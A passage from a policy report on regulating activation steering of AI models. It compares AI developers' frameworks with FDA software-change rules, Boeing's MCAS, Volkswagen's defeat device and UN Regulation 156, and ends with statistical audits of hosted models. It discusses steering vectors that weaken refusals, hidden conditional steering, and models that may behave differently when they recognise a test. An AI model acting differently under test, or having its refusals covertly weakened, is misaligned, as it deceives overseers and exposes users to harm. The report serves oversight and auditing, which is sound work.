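| Use or safeguards change | An account of noteworthy changes to safeguards, generally in the next risk report | A new risk assessment and updated report if new uses or integrations raise the risk enough to undermine the old assessment |
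| An updated model comes out | No risk report for each release; system cards are separate | Possibly some lighter tests |

Steering rarely makes a model significantly more capable, so it would seldom lead to a separate analysis at Anthropic. The promise about safeguards is more likely to apply. If a risk report described how well a model refused requests about weapons, and a steering vector later weakened those refusals, Anthropic would have to report the change if the company considered it noteworthy. Anthropic also promises a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk, which would be hard to do without some testing.

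The public might not learn about a new steering vector for about seven months. Each risk report covers the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later, so a vector added the day after that date could go unreported until then. Anthropic would still have to report a vector it removed in the meantime, because it also promises to discuss temporary departures from the practices it described.

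In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic refers to unauthorised "modification of models (including via stolen or modified model weights)". The word "including" implies that there are ways to modify a model without stealing or changing its weights, and steering is an obvious one. But the passage concerns attackers and disloyal employees, not the company's own product changes.

In its framework, OpenAI promises to reassess a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". This is the framework's closest equivalent to "substantially modified", a phrase it doesn't contain. Steering that weakened refusals could undermine that case, but OpenAI would need some evidence of this before it had to reassess the model. OpenAI also limits the promise to models covered by the EU AI Act. It is therefore debatable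 whether the framework explains, as SB 53 requires, how OpenAI decides that a modification is substantial.

At the six-monthly review, OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. A steering vector like Xiong and colleagues' compliance vector, which weakened refusals and was not meant to add any capability, might therefore not trigger an update unless OpenAI already had grounds to reassess the model.

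Lighter tests are the most natural response to a new steering vector. OpenAI's framework says the company "may" run them when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's "risk profile" has materially changed. Steering could meet the second condition, but the wording does not commit OpenAI to running the tests.

Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, had more precise triggers. The company aimed to retest its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also accounts for better algorithms, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. These triggers suit a model still in training, but adding a steering vector after release would not have met either one, because it uses almost no compute and involves no fine-tuning. Google DeepMind has since revised the framework.

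## Medical devices: approving software changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has rules on changing approved software that are much more detailed than those in any AI law. Manufacturers must judge each change by what it could do to patients, whichever part of the software it alters. Since December 2022, they have also been able to ask the FDA to approve future changes at the same time as the device.

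### When a changed device needs a new submission

Many medical devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A federal regulation (21 CFR 807.81) requires a new 510(k) for a major change to the device's intended use, or for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how to apply this rule to software. This FDA guidance is not binding, but the agency still listed it as final in 2026.

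The FDA counts any software change as a design change, even if the manufacturer calls it a patch or a tweak. Adding a steering vector would almost certainly qualify, whether the vector is in the program that runs the model or written into the model's bias. The manufacturer then works through five questions. The examples on the right are for a hypothetical device that summarises patient records.

| Question | If the answer is yes | Steering example |
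|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect? | Record the change | Unlikely, since steering usually has other effects |
| 2. Does it only return the device to its cleared specification? | Record the change | Removing a vector |
| 3a. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control? | New 510(k) likely | A vector that could make the model leave out drug allergies |
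| 3b. Does it add or alter a safety measure needed to prevent serious harm? | New 510(k) likely | A vector that changes when the model refuses to suggest a dose |
| 4. Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance tied to the intended use? | New 510(k) likely | A vector that shortens the summaries |

If none of these questions leads to a submission, the manufacturer usually just records the change and its reasoning.

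Two of the FDA's examples involve changes to a surgical robot, and only one of the changes requires a new 510(k). The robot has two sets of position sensors and stops if they disagree by more than a threshold. False alarms distract the surgeon, so the manufacturer adjusts the thresholds. In one example, the manufacturer calculates movement more accurately, and the instrument's tip still moves no further after a fault than the cleared specification allows. Under Question 3b, this change does not require a new 510(k). In the other, the manufacturer loosens the specification to let the tip move further. This change does require a new 510(k), even though the manufacturer analyzed the wider limit and found it safe.

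Steering against over-refusal is a similar change, because it tries to stop a safety measure from going off by mistake. By analogy, a manufacturer could avoid a new submission under question 3b only if the steered model still met the cleared standard for refusing harmful requests. That standard would have to cover attack prompts, because the models that Goyal and Daumé steered would have passed a test that used only plainly worded requests.

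The manufacturer first decides whether a change needs a new 510(k) by assessing its risks, before testing it. If the change could significantly affect safety, it needs a new 510(k) even when every test goes well. If the manufacturer decides against a submission, it must still test the change and reconsider if a result is unexpected. The FDA avoids a difficulty in the AI Act, under which a company may have to test a change to learn whether the rule on changes applies. The FDA also accepts that nobody can calculate the probability of a software failure by traditional statistical methods. If a manufacturer can't estimate the overall probability of harm, it should judge the risk by severity alone.

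In principle, small changes can't add up unnoticed, because the manufacturer compares each new version with the device the FDA last cleared, not with the previous version. A company that raised a steering strength in ten small steps would have to assess the whole increase at the tenth. Manufacturers must also keep records of every change and show them to FDA investigators on request, so an investigator could learn about a steering vector that ran for only two days.

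The main weakness is that the manufacturer applies the test to its own product. The FDA admits that it and manufacturers sometimes interpret "significant" differently, and a company that decides not to submit a change may not learn the FDA's view until an inspection.

### Predetermined change control plans

Manufacturers of AI devices often want to retrain their models on new data, and most useful retraining could significantly affect performance. Section 515C of the federal device law, added in December 2022, lets them submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, they can later make the changes in the plan without a new submission each time. The FDA set out what it expects of these plans for AI devices in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and reissued the guidance in August 2025.

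A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each change and how it will affect the device. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and update devices in use. It includes the pass marks, fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

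If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record the result and leave the device unchanged. A manufacturer that departs from the plan will probably need a new submission, and if it sells devices without one, the FDA can seize them or go to court. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission too.

One of the FDA's hypothetical cases is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity (the share of real emergencies the software detects) falls by no more than a set margin. If a retrained model meets this condition, the manufacturer can release it immediately. In a variation of the case, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer can't advertise this ability without a new submission,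 because the plan contained no tests for it.

The FDA also recommends that the label mention the plan, and that the manufacturer update the label as it makes changes and tell users about differences in performance. A hidden safeguard like the one in Claude Fable 5 would be hard to reconcile with these recommendations.

Few devices have such plans so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7 per cent. Fifteen of these were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) groups the acceptable changes into three kinds: new inputs, such as images from another scanner; a changed model, such as one that has been retrained; and slight changes in use, such as adding a group of patients.

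The manufacturer of Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has already used its plan to update the program. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the retrained version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly clears). The manufacturer used each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version was no worse for particular groups of patients.

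In these cases the manufacturer could measure errors by comparing the device's output with a diagnosis. A program that writes text is harder to assess, and the FDA had little experience with such programs. As of April 2026, it had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices but none based on generative AI, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

### MDCG 2020-3 and the EU's device rules

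The EU's guidance on significant changes to medical devices, MDCG 2020-3, was written by a group of national device regulators and has a much narrower purpose than the FDA's. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that it covers only devices still sold under certificates from before the current Medical Device Regulation. These devices lose their transitional status if they change significantly. For devices certified under the current regulation, manufacturers handle changes through their quality systems, supervised by notified bodies, the organisations that certify devices. MDCG 2020-3 therefore wouldn't settle whether such a device needs a fresh assessment after steering. Its concept of a significant change also differs from the AI Act's "substantial modification".

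Article 43(4) of the AI Act has an exception similar to the FDA's plans, but it doesn't specify how much detail a manufacturer must give about future changes. A proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation would also introduce change plans. Many manufacturers now stop changing their AI models once a device is on sale because of the cost of reassessment, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. Plans would only partly solve this, since they cover just the changes that a manufacturer can foresee when it applies.

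### A steering plan for a clinical text assistant

Suppose the FDA has authorised a medical device that reads a hospital patient's record and drafts a summary for the doctor taking over the case. Doctors find the summaries too long, and the manufacturer has a steering vector that shortens them. Shorter summaries could leave out something important, so under question 4 the change would probably need a new submission. The manufacturer instead applies for a plan with the following contents (all figures are invented).

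| Part of the plan | Contents |
|---|---|
| Description of the change | One vector, stored in a file with a recorded checksum (a code that reveals any alteration). The program adds it after layer 20 of model version 3, at every token of the summary. Permitted strengths are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with the same strength at every hospital and no other vector active. |
| Test data | 2,000 patient records from hospitals whose data played no part in making the vector. Each contains one critical fact, such as a drug allergy, that two doctors have identified. |
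| Acceptance tests | At each strength, summaries are at least 20 per cent shorter. The share that omit the critical fact rises by less than 1 percentage point, even at the top of the 95 per cent confidence interval. The same limit applies to invented facts and to harmful answers, with and without attack prompts. |
| Update procedure | An engineer makes the change by hand. The manufacturer tells doctors about it and puts the strength and the measured omission rate on the label. |
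| Withdrawal rule | Each month, doctors check 500 summaries from normal use. If 18 or more omit a critical fact, the manufacturer sets the strength to 0. It does the same before any update to the model. |
| Impact assessment | Benefit: doctors are more likely to read the whole summary. Main risk: a doctor who doesn't know about an allergy prescribes the wrong drug. |

To test for omissions, the manufacturer runs the program on the same records with and without steering. Let b be the number of critical facts that only the steered version omits, c the number that only the unsteered version omits, and n the number of records. Then

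increase = (b − c) / n

top of interval = increase + 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose the unsteered version omits 40 of the 2,000 facts, or 2 per cent, and the tests give these results:

| Strength | b | c | Increase, percentage points | Top of interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.45 | Pass |
| 0.5 | 14 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.68 | Pass |
| 0.75 | 19 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.98 | Pass |
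| 1 | 26 | 10 | 0.80 | 1.39 | Fail |

At strength 1, the measured increase is below the limit, but the true increase could plausibly be above it. The manufacturer records the failure and doesn't use that strength. If the other tests also go well, it can use any of the other three strengths without a new submission.

The withdrawal rule is a compromise between avoiding false alarms and catching faults quickly. If the omission rate stayed at 2 per cent, a monthly sample would contain ten omissions on average and would reach 18 about once in 75 months. If the rate doubled, the sample would reach 18 in about seven months out of ten. A serious fault could therefore last for a month or more. With a larger sample, doctors would find it sooner but spend more time checking. The manufacturer needs no further permission to withdraw the change, because at strength 0 the program is the version that the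 FDA authorised, so question 2 applies.

The FDA might not accept such a plan. Its examples of suitable changes to a model mostly involve retraining, though it does not present them as a complete list. It also expects changes in a plan to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness. Convenience alone might not justify shorter summaries, so the manufacturer would need evidence that doctors overlook facts in long ones.

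Conditional steering would need a longer plan. If the program steered only for records above a certain length, the manufacturer would have to specify that length and test records just above and below it. If a classifier decided when to steer, the manufacturer would also have to test the classifier for errors.

The manufacturer might also seek permission to use any vector made by a stated method. A regulator would then want to know what share of those vectors would be likely to fail the tests. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) points out that neither the FDA nor the AI Act explicitly calls for such a failure rate.

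### Using the same method for general-purpose models

The plan for the text assistant depends on the device's intended use. Because the program only summarises records for doctors, the manufacturer knows which records to test, which errors matter and how serious they are. A general-purpose model is not limited to one use, so the same vector that shortens medical summaries would also affect legal advice, computer code and conversations about suicide. A developer could not write acceptance tests for every use.

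It could still write a plan for a few properties, such as refusals of harmful requests and honesty about poor work. A regulator could then approve steering based on those properties, but would know little about other side effects, such as the political shifts that Siu and colleagues found.

Measuring errors is also harder. Fibresolve's answers can be compared with a diagnosis, but developers often use another AI model to judge long written answers. The choice of judge can determine the result, as it did in the tests of Xiong and colleagues' compliance vector. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no standard of accuracy for AI judges. A plan for a general-purpose model would therefore have to name the judge and include a check of its verdicts against human ones.

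Permitted ranges are also harder to set for steering. In one of the FDA's examples, the maker of software that analyses skin lesions may add any smartphone whose camera meets a minimum specification. This is reasonable because a better camera is unlikely to make the software worse. Steering strength has no equivalent safe direction, since a vector can do more harm at a middle strength than at a lower or higher one. The plan for the text assistant therefore lists four strengths instead of permitting everything from 0.25 to 1. To use a strength of 0.6, which is not in the plan, the manufacturer would have to test it first and would probably need a new submission as well. A developer that wanted finer control could list more strengths but would have to run more tests.

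The FDA is unsure how to regulate generative AI. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper with 26 questions, which is not guidance (Lenz 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). The agency suggests judging risk by how strongly a product directs its user, or acts alone, and by how much harm a wrong output could do (Covington 2026). It also raises the possibility of repeating a standard set of tests after a change (*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*). That would suit steering if the tests included attacks. By November the FDA had received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice (RAPS, *GenAI*).

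Under the discussion paper, when a device is built on another company's model, the model's developer could file confidential information about it with the FDA for device manufacturers to rely on in their own submissions. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that this filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that each manufacturer would still have to show that its device was safe. But the manufacturer, like the provider of a recruitment tool under the AI Act, might not know if the developer later added hidden steering.

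This is easier to deal with for ordinary components. In another of the FDA's examples, a supplier changes the blood-oxygen sensor used in a patient monitor, and the sensor reports a new version number. The monitor's manufacturer has to update its software to accept the new sensor, so it can't miss the change. AI developers could give device manufacturers the same warning by changing a model's version number whenever they change its steering, even if the weights stay the same.

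## Aircraft and cars: two software changes that escaped approval

US regulators approve an airliner's design and a car's emissions before the manufacturer can sell either, much as the FDA does with medical devices. In two cases, they did not understand how the software they approved would behave. While testing the 737 MAX, Boeing made a late change with large effects. It let one of the plane's flight-control functions move part of the tail four times as far as before, and did not update the main safety assessment. Volkswagen's engine software had two modes from the start, and regulators had seen only the one it used when it detected the official emissions test. On the road, the software let the car pollute far more.

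### How Boeing enlarged MCAS

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX, an update of a 1960s airliner, in March 2017. Its larger engines tended to lift the nose when the plane was already at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor near the nose showed too steep an angle, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

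Boeing originally restricted MCAS to high speeds and to conditions that airline flights rarely meet, and limited its stabiliser movements to 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

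Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA then asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, to review the plane's certification. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), traces MCAS through successive revisions of its software requirements.

| Revision | What it contained | Boeing's documented safety analysis |
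|---|---|---|
| C | A lookup table with values for high speed only | Failure and safety analyses |
| D | Low-speed values, which Boeing added during flight tests | None found |
| E | The version that the FAA certified | None found |

A lookup table is a list of numbers that a program reads, so adding values to it takes little new code. Boeing considered high speed the critical case, so it did not revise the assessment.

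According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing did recheck one part of its analysis. Its pilots tried the enlarged version in a motion simulator, and Boeing left the hazard rating for an unwanted activation at "major", the second-lowest of four grades. But the tests moved the stabiliser without reproducing a fault that could cause the movement. In both crashes, a wrong reading from a single sensor caused the movement and also set off speed and altitude alerts and a stall warning that shook the captain's controls. The pilots did not react as Boeing had assumed.

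Boeing expected a pilot to respond within four seconds. MCAS turned the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it could move it by about 1.1 degrees in that time, which Boeing thought a pilot could overcome. The two limits made a large difference if the pilot was slower:

time to reach the limit = limit ÷ speed of movement

At this speed, MCAS would have reached the original limit after 2.2 seconds (0.6 ÷ 0.27) and stopped before Boeing expected the pilot to act. It needed 9.3 seconds to reach the new limit (2.5 ÷ 0.27), so safety now depended much more on the pilot. The first automatic nose-down movements on the two planes that crashed lasted 10 and 9 seconds. MCAS could also start again five seconds after a pilot's correction, and it did so more than 20 times on the first of the two flights. Boeing had judged repeated activations to be no worse than a single one, assuming that the crew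 would fully correct each one.

The original version may also have been unsafe. In November 2012, more than three years before the enlargement, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took over ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result catastrophic. The House committee found that Boeing cited this test repeatedly in internal documents but never told the FAA about it.

### Who knew about the change

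Knowledge of the enlarged MCAS was very uneven, even inside the FAA.

| Group | What they knew before the first crash |
|---|---|
| Boeing's programme leaders | They approved the redesign on 30 March 2016 |
| FAA flight-test staff | They knew that MCAS now worked at low speed |
| FAA certification engineers | They did not know of the change and had not examined MCAS in detail |
| The FAA official who reviewed the manuals | He or she did not know of the change and let Boeing remove MCAS from them |
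| Airline pilots | Their manuals did not explain MCAS |

The account of the FAA's engineers comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), which describes an investigation by the Department of Transportation's Inspector General. About three hours after Boeing's leaders approved the redesign, a Boeing pilot asked the FAA to take MCAS out of the manuals. The House committee could not determine whether the pilot knew about the approval.

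Boeing told the committee that it had informed the FAA and foreign regulators about the low-speed version many times, and that FAA staff had watched it in flight. This is at least partly true. But Boeing never updated its certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment, the documents a certification engineer would have checked. According to Insurance Journal (2020), the Inspector General blamed poor communication both within the FAA and between the FAA and Boeing.

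Boeing's employees also had reasons to play the software down. According to notes from a 2013 meeting, they warned that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training, so they planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. Boeing points out that the team decided to keep the name MCAS, and the committee accepts that the description was technically accurate. The description was also useful to Boeing, because the FAA relied on manufacturers to identify significant changes. According to Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, Boeing did not identify MCAS as a significant change, so the FAA concentrated on other things.

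The FAA had only 45 people in the office that oversaw the about 1,500 Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to those employees. It initially kept the safety analyses related to MCAS, but delegated those too in the last months before approval. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team believed that FAA involvement would probably have produced a safer design.

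Even in the final tests, some flights in late 2016 still used the older, weaker MCAS because Boeing was continuing to update it (The Nation Thailand, *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*). A developer that tests a model and adds steering afterwards makes the same mistake of testing a different version from the one it deploys.

### Rules on changed aircraft, before and after the crashes

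Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, the parts of an aircraft that a manufacturer changes, and any parts that those changes affect, must generally meet the latest requirements. The manufacturer does not have to reassess the rest. The review team concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, and that the rule worked for separate changes but not for interactions between them.

Earlier 737s also had angle sensors, and Boeing reused its old assumptions about how a crew would handle a wrong reading. Those assumptions no longer held on the MAX, because a wrong reading could also make the new MCAS software push the nose down.

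Boeing's engineers didn't regard MCAS as novel, partly because a military tanker already used it. But the tanker's version took readings from at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and a pilot could stop it by pulling back on the stick. Boeing could therefore learn little about the MAX's version from evidence from the tanker.

After the first crash, the FAA drafted a review that found gaps in Boeing's information but no breach of the rules. The Inspector General's later audit, summarised by the Department of Transportation OIG (2021), concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. If so, stricter enforcement of the existing rules would not have been enough.

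Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both of the plane's sensors. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) records that an independent board evaluated the redesign and that the FAA accepted a new, integrated safety assessment in 2020. A provision of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires the FAA to make applicants list all new systems and intended changes in a single document at the start (text reproduced by CustomsMobile). That list would have drawn attention to the original MCAS but missed its enlargement, because it covers only what the applicant knows at that point, and Boeing enlarged MCAS almost four years after applying for certification.

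In January 2024 the FAA proposed that manufacturers submit safety-critical information and continue disclosing it after certification. It updated its interim policy on the subject in March 2026 with *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants*. Broderick's *New FAA Policy Would Mandate 'Safety Critical' Changes As 'Major'* describes a draft policy under which any safety-critical change to an existing design counts as a major change. This still depends on someone recognising that the change is safety-critical, which Boeing had not done.

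Reform of the Changed Product Rule has been slower. The FAA set up a committee on it in April 2024 and extended its work in 2026 through the *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Charter*. The committee was still making recommendations in July 2026, when its *CPR ARC Phase 2 Addendum* gave examples of changes it considers substantial, significant or not significant. Aviation regulators evidently also need examples to apply these terms.

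### What the MAX case means for steering

A rule based on the amount of code changed would not have covered the new MCAS values, just as the European Commission's compute threshold does not cover steering vectors. The new values mattered because they let the software move the stabiliser further and in more situations. The closest equivalents in steering are its strength and the conditions that switch it on, so applying a tested vector to more requests calls for the same caution as raising its strength.

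Boeing assessed Revision C but sold Revision E. If the FAA had required every assessment to name the version it covered, and had refused to certify any other version, an inspector could have found the mismatch without understanding aerodynamics. The same check would suit AI models. A safety report could identify the weights, the steering vector, the permitted strengths and the switching conditions. A change to any of these would show that the report no longer described the running system and that someone had to decide which tests to repeat.

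The sensor example suggests also checking components that the developer hasn't changed. Suppose a filter trained on ordinary prose blocks a model's dangerous replies. If steering makes the model answer in JSON, the filter might miss dangerous replies that it used to catch, and testing the model alone would not reveal this.

The comparison has limits. MCAS had one function and moved one control surface, so engineers could list its possible failures and calculate their effects. A steering vector can alter a model's refusals, political views and reasoning at once, and no comparable method exists for predicting which will change. Analysis on paper would therefore be less useful than in aviation, and evaluators would have to rely more on tests. Steering can also cause harm without any malfunction, whereas the MAX crashes began with a faulty sensor.

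Testing a model is also faster and cheaper than testing an aircraft. The MAX took almost five years to certify, and a similar process for every steering vector would stop most useful changes to AI products. But a developer can rerun thousands of harmful requests automatically, without pilots or an aircraft, so it is reasonable to require some tests after changes much smaller than those that require new test flights for an airliner.

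### Volkswagen's emissions software

Before selling a car in the US, a manufacturer must show the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the car's exhaust meets legal limits. The standard test runs the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. Volkswagen's diesel software monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. If these matched the test, the software ran the emission controls fully. Otherwise it reduced their effect, and the car released far more nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog.

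Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference without seeing any of the software. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had commissioned them to measure how diesel cars performed on American roads. They put portable measuring equipment in a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, and drove the cars on five routes in California. They also drove the Passat from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, almost 4,000 kilometres. The Volkswagens took the standard test in a California state laboratory as well. The legal limit was 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, and the researchers published these results in May 2014:

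| | Jetta | Passat |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test, grams per kilometre | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| On the road, as a multiple of the limit | 15–35 | 5–20 |
| On the road, grams per kilometre | 0.65–1.5 | 0.22–0.86 |
| On the road, as a multiple of the same car's laboratory result | 29–68 | 13–54 |

(The last two rows follow from the first two and the limit.) The BMW generally stayed at or below the limit on the road, which showed that a diesel car could meet the standard in real traffic. It also made faulty equipment an unlikely explanation for the Volkswagens' results.

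The measurements did not show why the Volkswagens polluted so much, and the researchers did not accuse the company of cheating. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled about 500,000 cars in December 2014 for a software update. California's regulator retested the cars and found little improvement. Volkswagen admitted cheating only in September 2015, after the regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. The cheating software had been in American cars since the 2009 model year. The EPA said in its first notice that about 482,000 cars were affected and that they emitted up to 40 times the limit.

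### A duty to disclose conditional behaviour

Volkswagen had broken a disclosure rule as well as the emission limits. US regulations define an auxiliary emission control device as any element of a car's design that senses temperature, speed, gear or another condition in order to switch on, adjust, delay or switch off part of the emission controls. Such a device can consist entirely of software. A carmaker applying for approval must list and explain every such device, including the legal ones.

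The regulations ban some of these devices, called defeat devices, which make the emission controls less effective under conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. A device is exempt if, for instance, the standard test substantially includes those conditions, or if the device protects the engine from damage or prevents an accident. A carmaker may therefore weaken the controls briefly to protect an engine, but it has to tell the EPA and justify the decision.

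This approach would suit conditional steering, which also detects a condition and changes behaviour in response. The weakening of Fable 5's answers on AI development is an example. The table adapts the carmaker's duties to a developer.

| What a carmaker must explain | What an AI developer could explain |
|---|---|
| What the device senses | What the classifier or condition vector detects, and the threshold |
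| What it controls | The vector, layers and strength, and which part of the answer they affect |
| Why it needs to weaken the emission controls, if it does | Why it needs to weaken refusals, honesty or the quality of answers, with test results |
| Why it is not a defeat device | Why safety tests show the same behaviour that users get |

Under a disclosure rule modelled on the one for cars, the duty to disclose would depend on what an element does, so a developer could not avoid it by choosing a different technique. The rule would cover all three methods Anthropic named for its June safeguard, whether or not they add weights.

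It would not cover a constant steering vector, which is active for every request. That gap matters less, because the vector will be active during safety tests if the developer tests the deployed configuration. Conditional steering is harder to catch because it may never switch on during tests. The two kinds of steering therefore need different rules, and disclosure matters most for the conditional kind.

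The Volkswagen case also shows a weakness in the duty, because a dishonest company can leave a device off the list. The duty still helps regulators, because once they find an undisclosed device, they can punish the omission without first proving how much harm the device did. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties in the US, but regulators might not have found the violation without the road tests.

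Outsiders can test a car more easily than a commercial AI model. The researchers could drive a Volkswagen wherever they liked, and the company could not alter its software between measurements. An AI developer can change a model on its own servers between two requests, and may recognise a tester's account. The researchers also had to measure only one substance and compare it with a legal limit. Testers who see only a model's outputs have a harder task, because whether steering has made the model less honest is much less clear-cut.

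An engineer can point to the lines of code that make a car detect a test. But a language model may learn during training to behave differently when it recognises a test, without anyone having written that condition or knowing where it is in the weights. Developers therefore cannot list every condition that changes a model's behaviour, though they can reasonably list the ones they added.

### Software versions under UN Regulation 156

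Carmakers now send new software to cars over the internet, sometimes years after the sale. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, covers these updates. The EU has applied it to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The US does not use the UN system.

A carmaker must first obtain a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its process of managing updates. For each update, it must assess and record whether the new software affects any approved system. It must also consider which other systems depend on the updated one, and whether the update adds or enables functions that were absent when the vehicle was approved. If the update affects the approval, the carmaker must return to the authority, which may extend the approval or require a new one.

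The regulation also provides for an identification number, the RXSWIN, for the software relevant to each approval. The X stands for the number of another UN regulation, so R157SWIN identifies the software behind automated lane keeping. An inspector can read the number through a standard port in the car. The carmaker records which software each number covers, with checksums, and must issue a new number when a software change leads to an extended or new approval.

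Regulation 156 defines software to include data as well as instructions. That definition would cover a lookup table like the one in MCAS, and also a steering vector, even if the program that uses them stayed the same. An AI regulator could also adapt the numbering, giving one number to the configuration that passed tests on harmful requests and another to the one that passed tests of honesty. A developer that added a vector would have to judge, for each number, whether the old results still held.

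The carmaker still makes the first judgement about each update, as Boeing did when it decided that low-speed MCAS needed no new safety analysis. Regulation 156 requires the carmaker to record that judgement so that an authority can check the reasoning later. A similar rule for steering should specify tests that the developer must run before deciding that a vector is irrelevant. Otherwise, the developer could in good faith record a mistaken expectation that the vector would not affect refusals.

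An inspector can compare the software in a car with the register. Customers of a hosted model can see only the version number that the provider sends them, and the provider could leave that number unchanged after adding a steering vector. Customers would have to trust the number unless the provider could prove which configuration had produced the answer.

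## Detecting steering from a model's outputs

Customers of a hosted model usually see only its answers, but they can compare many of these with answers from a version they trust. Since 2024, researchers have used such comparisons to catch hosts that serve a different model from the one they advertise. The same tests could probably reveal a steering vector that is active for every request, although nobody appears to have tried. Steering that affects only a few requests is much harder to find. Even a clear difference in answers doesn't prove that steering caused it.

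### How a two-sample test works

Language models generate text partly at random, so two different answers to the same prompt don't show that the model has been changed. An auditor has to compare two sets of answers with a two-sample test. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes how to do this with few requests. The auditor collects answers from a reference, such as a copy of an open model on her own computer, then sends the same prompts to the live service.

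Next she measures how far apart the two sets are. Gao and colleagues got the best results from a form of maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of distance, that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

distance = average match within the reference + average match within the service − 2 × average match between the two

Suppose the prompt asks for a three-word weather report, and the auditor collects two answers from each source.

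| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | cold and wet | cold and grey |
| Live service | mild but wet | mild but grey |

The two reference answers match in two positions, and so do the two live ones. Of the four pairs that combine a reference answer with a live one, two match only in the last word and two don't match at all, for an average of 0.5 matching positions. The distance is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3.

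To see whether chance could explain this, the auditor mixes the four answers together, divides them into two pairs at random and calculates the distance again. There are three ways to divide them, with distances of 3, 0 and −3. (The true distance can't be negative, but an estimate from so few answers can.) Even if the two sources were identical, the original division would have a one-in-three chance of producing the largest distance, so four answers are far too few. With hundreds of answers, the auditor can try thousands of random divisions. She reports a difference if, say, fewer than 5 per cent of those divisions give a distance at least as large as the original.

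Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 Wikipedia passages and collected an average of ten continuations of each, up to 50 tokens long. They accepted a 5 per cent rate of false alarms. The test's median power (its chance of detecting a real change) was 77.4 per cent across several kinds of quantisation and watermarking, which hides statistical marks in the text. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time, even when a model was fine-tuned on computer code but tested on other text.

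They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of them differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies in the audit, and its services passed every test. The paper discloses this and notes that no audited company saw the results before publication.

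### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

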